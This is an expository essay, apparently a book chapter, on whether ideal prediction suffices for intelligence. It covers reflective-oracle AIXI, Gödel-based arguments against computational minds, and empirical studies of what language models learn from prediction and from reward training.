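Leike and colleagues study the class of all policies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can follow. This class contains every computable policy. It also contains the best policies for agents whose priors cover the class, if a program can approximate those priors from below. They prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable by searching longer and more precise lists of answers for ones that don't contradict themselves. AIXI isn't limit computable, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, although agents that come close to its expected reward are. The version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle is therefore easier to approximate than the original, and Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

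All the agents have to consult the same oracle, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because a shared oracle can coordinate their choices. Suppose two drivers each want to keep to the same side of the road as the other, and each asks the oracle what the other will do. Some consistent oracles make both keep left and others make both keep right, so the oracle they share determines which side they use. Real drivers need a law or a custom for that.

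A grain of truth also doesn't ensure good decisions if the agents have to learn about their environment as well as about each other. A Bayesian agent can still explore too little, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior. Leike and colleagues therefore prove convergence in unknown environments for agents that use Thompson sampling, which means they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. These agents explore enough for play to approach a Nash equilibrium.

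### Agents that predict their own actions

None of AIXI's hypotheses predicts its actions. The most direct way to include the agent in its world is to apply the Solomonoff prior to the whole record of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI can provably fail to learn even an environment that returns the agent's last action as its next percept. For some sequences of actions, the agent's confidence that the next percept will match the action it has just taken never settles near certainty, although a person would soon notice the pattern. This can happen because a hypothesis in joint AIXI can gain weight by predicting the actions well even if it predicts the percepts badly. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses gain weight only by predicting percepts.

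The result is less damaging than it first appears. If we rescale the agent's forecasts so that their probabilities sum to one, then whatever actions the agent takes, it eventually learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open. Also, no program could produce the troublesome sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it.

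*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) develops a much fuller theory of agents that predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes both the agent, including how it learns, and its environment. The main results assume that the agent gives nonzero probability to the universe it inhabits. Its forecasts of its own actions and percepts then converge to the correct probabilities. When several such agents interact, their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs.

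Reflective oracles make it possible to construct agents that satisfy the assumption. The agents' hypothesis class includes every computable universe and gives simpler ones more weight. These agents can predict one another consistently, even though each must account for the others' predictions of it.

The preference for simple universes also makes an agent expect others to resemble it. Suppose describing one agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000, so the prior strongly favours the copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always provides some information about its environment.

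This can change what the agent does. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. According to standard game theory, the agent should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the copy does. But if the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its action as evidence about the world as well as a cause of what happens next.

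Treating its own pick as evidence misled the predictor in the box game only because it reasoned as if it were the expert. The quality of evidential reasoning depends on how accurately the agent models itself, and an accurate self-model would have prevented this mistake. The convergence theorem helps, but it covers only what actually happens. An agent that always defects never sees what happens when it cooperates, so it may go on believing that its copy would defect even then.

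These theories support the inductivist in one respect, since they treat self-knowledge as one more thing to learn by prediction. But the agent needs a hypothesis class that contains itself, and the known way to build a large class of this kind relies on an oracle that no program can fully replace. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

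Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical approach in 2012. In their most extreme version, the agent is only a string of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world, so the world can overwrite it at any time. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of being inside the world but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### Putnam's argument from Gödel's theorems

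A reasoner that forms beliefs about itself can also ask whether its own reasoning is reliable. In the 1930s, the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems that limit how fully it can answer. They apply to formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules whose theorems a program can list. If such a system is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, there is a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove, and it can't prove its own consistency.

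Some philosophers have tried to use these theorems to show that the mind isn't a machine. Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, divides the argument into two steps. The first is that any program that proves theorems works within some formal system. The second is that for any formal system there is a sentence that the system can't prove but that mathematicians can infer is true. But the usual way to infer this requires knowing that the system is consistent. In reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, Putnam similarly objected that a program describing a whole human mind might be too long for anyone to read, in which case nobody could establish that it was consistent.

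Putnam's own arguments avoid this mistake. His book *Representation and Reality* (1988) attacks functionalism, a view he had once defended, which holds that a mind is a kind of program. *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (Buechner, 2020) reconstructs one of the book's arguments, which is about mathematics. Suppose a program P describes all correct human reasoning in mathematics. By listing the functions that P can prove always give an answer, one can define a new function that differs from every function on the list. If people could prove that P is sound, they could prove that the new function also always gives an answer. P could then prove it too, so the function would be on the list, a contradiction.

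Putnam extends the argument to induction in *Reflexive reflections* (1985). In Buechner's account, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program P accepts exactly those sentences that people would be justified in accepting, whether by deduction or by induction.
2. By Gödel's method, there is a sentence of arithmetic, L, that is true if and only if P never accepts L.
3. If P accepted L, L would be false. So we are justified in trusting P only if we are justified in believing that P never accepts L.
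4. Believing that P never accepts L amounts to believing L.

If we were justified in trusting P, we would therefore be justified in believing L. By the first premise, P would then accept L, and L would be false. Putnam concludes that we could never be justified in accepting P as a complete and correct description of our reasoning. This conclusion leaves open whether such a program exists.

A reasoner that uses probabilities "accepts L" when it gives L a probability above 1/2. Putnam's version applies to any mathematically definable procedure, even an uncomputable one, so uncomputability alone doesn't exempt the ideal predictor. To apply the argument to it, though, one would first have to decide which of its forecasts count as beliefs about arithmetic.

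This limitation doesn't seem to be a serious lack of intelligence. Anna can't believe the sentence "Anna will never believe this sentence" without making it false. Everyone else can believe it without difficulty, but we don't think Anna is less intelligent because she can't.

### Buechner's objections

Buechner's main objection is that Gödel's theorems rule out only a formal proof of a system's consistency within the system itself. A reasoner might still have good but less than certain grounds for believing the system is consistent. The logician Georg Kreisel suggested that inductive evidence and philosophical reflection could provide such grounds. Nobody has shown that people can use these methods but machines can't, and no other science requires mathematical certainty for its theories.

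A purely inductive reasoner might become confident that arithmetic is consistent because mathematicians have derived so many theorems without finding a contradiction. Kreisel doubted that this explains people's confidence well. He thought we have no suitable statistical principles for judging such evidence, and that people trust a formal system mainly because they have reflected on what its terms mean. His doubts are about the strength of the inductive evidence, which Gödel's theorems don't settle.

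Putnam tried to close this gap by applying Gödel's theorems to all methods of justification. Buechner replies that this requires expressing "is justified" in the language of arithmetic, which nobody has shown to be possible. He adds that if the argument did cover every method of inquiry, it would also cover the methods Putnam used to make it. In *Book Review*, an essay on Buechner's earlier book about Putnam, Hensel and Miłkowski (2014) summarise the resulting paradox by saying that Putnam's proof succeeds if and only if it fails.

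The paradox is a problem for anyone who thinks a method is unjustified unless we can prove it consistent. But Buechner's main objection already gives us a reason to reject that requirement, since mathematicians seem justified in using arithmetic even though arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Without the requirement, Putnam's argument no longer counts against a computational theory of the mind, so Buechner doesn't need the paradox.

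### Would other methods help?

Negarestani tries to avoid Buechner's objections by applying Putnam's argument only to a machine that reasons by computational induction alone. He claims in the Glass Bead essay that such a machine can never know whether it inhabits a "standard" model, in which its Gödel sentence is true, or a "non-standard" model, in which that sentence is false.

Negarestani's second claim is wrong about what follows from the theorems. In logic, a model of a set of axioms is a structure in which all the axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic is the ordinary whole numbers, while a non-standard model also contains "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. The Gödel sentence of a consistent system of arithmetic is true in the standard model and false in some non-standard models, but it is true in other non-standard models.

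He also seems to confuse two meanings of "model". In logic, a model is an interpretation of some sentences, and a machine isn't inside one the way it is inside a room. A related result is that no list of axioms in the usual logical language can exclude every non-standard model of arithmetic, but this limits human mathematicians who rely on such axioms as much as it limits a machine.

Negarestani's remedy is to combine induction with deduction, abduction and a grasp of meaning. However, if a program can carry out the combined methods, the sentences it can prove are the theorems of another formal system. If that system is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, it has its own Gödel sentence. Negarestani notes that the same question would arise if the inductive machine moved to a new computational system. It would also arise for a system with more methods.

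He could reply that a program can't grasp meaning. That would avoid the problem, but he would need an independent argument for that claim, because Gödel's theorems don't show that people can recognise mathematical truths by a method that no program could follow.

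## What systems trained to predict have learned

Large language models are the closest thing we have to a test of the competence question. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers first train it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to lower its logarithmic loss. If good prediction brings other abilities, these networks should have acquired some of them.

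Trained networks are imperfect evidence about ideal induction. No network is an ideal predictor, so if one lacks some ability, a better predictor might still have it. Most models in use have also been trained with rewards for good answers, and they often run with tools and extra memory, so their abilities may not come from prediction. The most informative experiments use networks trained only to predict, or compare one network before and after reward training.

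### Do trained networks approximate the ideal predictor?

There is a mathematical reason to expect networks trained to predict to make Bayesian forecasts, at least roughly. Suppose someone generates each training sequence by picking a task at random from a distribution w and then drawing a sequence from that task. The forecaster with the lowest average logarithmic loss on such data is the mixture predictor with the tasks as its hypotheses and w as its prior. Training a network to lower this loss therefore pushes it towards Bayesian forecasts, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

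For example, half the training sequences might come from a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, and half from a coin that does so one time in ten. After reading 1, 1, a well-trained network should give another 1 a probability of about 0.89, as the Bayesian mixture would. Its weights are fixed by then, so it adapts to the new sequence only through the symbols it has just read. Engineers call this in-context learning.

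In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to Solomonoff's predictor by training networks on the output of universal machines, with limits on the programs' length and running time. If the programs are random, the ideal predictor for such data approaches Solomonoff's as the limits rise. They report that networks can learn general prediction strategies from these data. But the approach to Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed only for a perfectly trained network, and real training always stops somewhat short.

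*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* works out how much a small shortfall can matter. Suppose a network's total loss is on average 0.01 bits higher than the mixture's. The extra prediction error is also tiny when averaged over tasks in proportion to their prior weights, but it can be very large on a single rare task. The network might forecast perfectly except after one particular opening that has a one-in-a-million probability, and then forecast 0.5 for each of the next 10,000 symbols. This adds at most 10,000 bits to the loss one time in a million, or 0.01 bits on average, so training hardly penalises it. Someone whose task always starts with that opening gets 10,000 useless forecasts. If that task has a prior weight of one in a million, the exact mixture would lose at most about 20 bits more than the true process.

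This proves that such a network could exist, not that training produces one. It fits the common experience that a model with excellent average scores can fail badly on an unusual task. It also supports adding more examples of rare but important tasks to the training data. If no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the extra error grows at most roughly in proportion to C.

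### Language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues measured how general a language model's predictions are. They used the predictions of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind had trained on text, to compress a billion bytes each of Wikipedia, small greyscale pieces of photographs, recorded speech and random symbols. Chinchilla processed the data in chunks of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

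| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Chinchilla, counting its weights | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 | 14,101 |

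Chinchilla beat PNG on photographs and FLAC on speech, although its training data consisted of websites, books and computer code. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%.) Some websites may have included images or recordings written out as text, but Delétang and colleagues think this unlikely. The model's predictions generally improved as it read further into a chunk, so it was picking up the regularities of each kind of data as it read. The small network, trained on Wikipedia, could not adapt to other kinds of data and more than doubled the size of the photographs. It had both fewer weights and narrower training data than Chinchilla, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

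The Hutter Prize uses the same Wikipedia file. Chinchilla reduced it to 83 million bytes, compared with 116 million for the contest's special-purpose programs and the 75 million that Hutter suggests for a person. However, Chinchilla had Wikipedia in its training data, and the prize also counts the size of the program. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 billion bytes. One could instead count only the training program and the loss during training, since a recipient could recover the model by repeating the training. Delétang and colleagues say that this method suits large networks better, but it required too much computation for them to try.

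*Language Modeling Is Compression* also reports a test in which Chinchilla completed photographs, given the first half of each row of pixels. The results looked plausible near the given pixels and got worse farther away. Good compression doesn't guarantee good continuations, because a compressor always forecasts from the true data, while a model that generates its own continuation builds on its earlier mistakes. The theorems about the ideal predictor likewise cover only forecasts from the true data.

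Networks like Chinchilla therefore share the ideal predictor's most important feature, the ability to adapt to many kinds of data without any change to the program. But their prior comes from a vast amount of human writing. When a model learns a new task from three examples in its prompt, it relies heavily on knowledge that people put into its training text. A defender of induction can reply that the network learned this prior through prediction, starting from random weights. That raises the question of what assumptions are built into a network before it has seen any data.

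### The simplicity bias of neural networks

In a 2025 study that Sterkenburg describes, Chris Mingard and colleagues examined this question for small networks. The networks compute Boolean functions, which take several yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. With seven inputs, for example, there are 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 answers specifies a function. Mingard and colleagues chose a network's weights at random, without training it, and checked which function it computed. Repeating this many times gives a probability for each function, and these probabilities serve as the network's prior.

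Mingard and colleagues found that simple functions were far more probable than complex ones. They measured complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns, and the probability roughly halved with each extra bit, so a function with a description ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less probable. The result hardly changed when they drew the weights from a different distribution. They suggest that if real data are simple in the same way, this bias would help explain why large networks generalise so well, and they note that it qualitatively resembles Solomonoff induction.

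Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but warns against treating this prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. It matches one type of compression algorithm, and every predictor favours whatever is short in some code. Two codes can differ greatly in what they make short. For example, a short program prints the digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low, but they contain no repetitions that a Lempel-Ziv compressor could exploit, so they look random by that measure. A learner biased towards what Lempel-Ziv can compress would therefore have no tendency to discover the rule that generates them.

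Sterkenburg thinks the link to an optimal predictor explains nothing about why networks succeed, because no computable method has the universal guarantee. His objection doesn't affect the experimental result. Networks seem to start with a useful bias toward regular patterns, though nobody deliberately built it in, and this makes it more plausible that a modest prior is enough to get learning started.

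### Is learning from the prompt Bayesian?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed a test based on the martingale property. If a forecaster thinks the order of the observations doesn't matter, their forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make after one more observation. Laplace's rule has this property. After two white balls and one black, it gives white a probability of 3/5. The next ball will raise that to 4/6 if it is white and lower it to 3/6 if it is black, and 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 is 3/5 again. If the average were different, the forecaster would expect to change their mind in a particular direction, which a Bayesian who thinks the order doesn't matter never does.

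In three experiments, Falck, Wang and Holmes found that language models violated this property. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

One objection is that the test assumes a particular kind of prior. Suppose a forecaster always gives an 80% chance that the next symbol will repeat the last one. After a 1, it gives another 1 a probability of 0.8, but its average forecast of a 1 for the symbol after that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it fails the test. Yet its forecasts are exactly right for a process in which symbols repeat 80% of the time, and a Bayesian who was certain of that process would make the same forecasts. Order matters in nearly all text, so it would be surprising if a model trained on text ignored it.

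This objection would let us call any consistent forecaster a Bayesian with a single hypothesis, because any set of consistent forecasts defines a probability measure. Sterkenburg mentions a related complaint, that someone can always reconstruct a conclusion afterwards as the result of Bayesian inference. The question is only interesting if we specify the hypotheses. If a prompt makes it clear that the data are independent tosses of one coin, a good Bayesian reader would switch to a prior that ignores order, and a model that keeps looking for streaks is making a mistake that people often make too. The violations are good evidence that language models fall short of the ideal on simple statistical problems, but they don't show that an ideal predictor would lack any ability.

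### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network can also predict well without learning the physical laws behind what it predicts. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets until it forecast their positions very accurately. They then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force on a planet determines how its motion changes.

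Vafa and colleagues gave the network a small amount of extra training on a new task to see how it extrapolated. In this case the task was to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If the network's forecasts already relied on something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the other forces right, but it got them wrong. When they used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers, the resulting law of force made no physical sense.

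*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data and a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model. Its title compares the network with Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The comparison partly defends the network, because Kepler could forecast where Mars would be without knowing the law of gravity, and nobody thinks he lacked general intelligence.

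A defender of ideal induction can also blame the network. On an ordinary universal machine, the Solomonoff prior would favour Newton's law over a patchwork of rules for different orbits, but this network evidently had different inductive biases. *From Kepler to Newton* likewise looks to those biases for an explanation. They could matter because a network that has access to a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve to it and extend the curve. If it had only a planet's latest position and velocity, it would have to work out how the velocity was about to change, which depends on the force.

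Anyone who offers this defence concedes that a network can forecast orbits accurately without finding the law. A language model trained on physics books could give the force on a planet, but only because people had already discovered the law.

### What training by reward adds

After learning to predict text, most current models go through reinforcement learning. In the most closely studied version, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them, for example by comparing each final number with the known solution. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. Researchers call this version reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the model before this stage the base model.

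If reward training teaches a model to solve problems the base model could not, training on prediction alone did not produce that ability. If reward training only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do, the ability came mostly from prediction.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving both models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if at least one answer was correct. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If reward training raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its success rate on B to zero, its average score on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but it can no longer solve B however many attempts it gets.

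This pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and problems that involve pictures. The following results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on a test of competition mathematics.

| Stage | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of reward training | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

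Of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the reward-trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the answers that the trained model wrote. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its answers to 25 very hard problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the base model limits what current reward training can achieve.

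Their own results are more mixed than this suggests. They compared six methods of reward training. On the same competition test, models trained with three of the methods matched the base model or scored slightly higher when allowed 256 attempts. On an easier test, all six methods raised the 256-attempt score a little. So reward training doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, though none of these runs widened it by much.

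Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems the model could solve. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is a form of prediction, because the smaller model learns to predict what the stronger one would write. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained by reward, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that induction alone is enough.

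### Studies that disagree

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the fall in the score for many attempts hides real gains. Training usually samples eight answers per problem. If even one is correct, the model probably succeeds often enough to solve the problem within 256 attempts anyway. At a success rate of 1/8, the chance of failing all 256 is about one in 10¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't improve the score for 256 attempts, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so worsen its performance on other problems. In their experiment, extending training from five passes through the problems to twenty raised the score for one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score for 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

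They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell. The newly solved problems alone are weak evidence of new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chen and colleagues analysed this sampling noise and, in a second experiment, trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. After this training, the score for 256 attempts rose above the base model's on two difficult tests.

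In that experiment, the training never showed the model a correct answer. It only made the sampled wrong answers less probable, which left more probability for other answers to which the model already gave some probability. One could describe this as learning something new or as uncovering what was already there. The gains were modest. With a method based on the same idea, the score for 256 attempts was unchanged on one test and rose by less than half a point on two others. On the fourth it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems on a test of 30.

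Other studies explain why the two sides can both find evidence. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the correct answer appears in 2% of attempts, eight samples have an 85% chance of missing it, and training can make the model settle on a wrong answer before it has produced the right one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues, reporting that reward training changes which answers the network produces without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

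*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can become able to solve new problems just by getting more reliable at steps it can already do. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the probability to 0.98 per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Before that practice, it could do each step but was unlikely to complete the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models seemed to learn to combine skills from their earlier training, and adds that it remains unclear whether models can learn completely new skills.

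The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that reward training mostly improves reliability on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its ability.

Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every string of tokens, so with unlimited attempts the base model would write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would do so. Reward training would give an ideal reasoner with unlimited search time no new solutions, but it can cut the number of attempts a real model needs to find a solution from 70,000 to three.

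The score for 256 attempts also overstates the base model's ability. Qwen2.5-7B produced at least one correct answer in 256 attempts for 69% of the competition problems, but someone with the answer key had to pick it out. Given one attempt, the model was right about one time in ten. Prediction seems to have supplied most of the mathematical knowledge in these experiments, while the ability to settle on a correct answer came largely from feedback about which answers were correct. Yue and colleagues tested models with between 7 and 32 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight model and a single set of training problems. Their results may not hold for the far larger training runs behind current systems.

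### What current systems can do

The strongest current systems can do much more than these models. One relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. It comes closer than a test of knowledge to measuring what Chollet means by intelligence, which is learning a new skill from little experience. People can solve all the games.

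In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software, which treats all companies' models alike. It scored 99.9% with other software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. When the test came out in March, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. These results are evidence against the claim that systems descended from text predictors cannot learn unfamiliar tasks by exploring them.

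These results don't show that prediction was enough. Both scores came from the same model, and the 37-point difference came from the software around it. The scores also don't show how much of the model's performance came from predicting text and how much from reward training. To find out, someone would have to test the base model on the same games with the same software. The software would have to turn the model's forecasts into moves, which already adds a rule for choosing actions.
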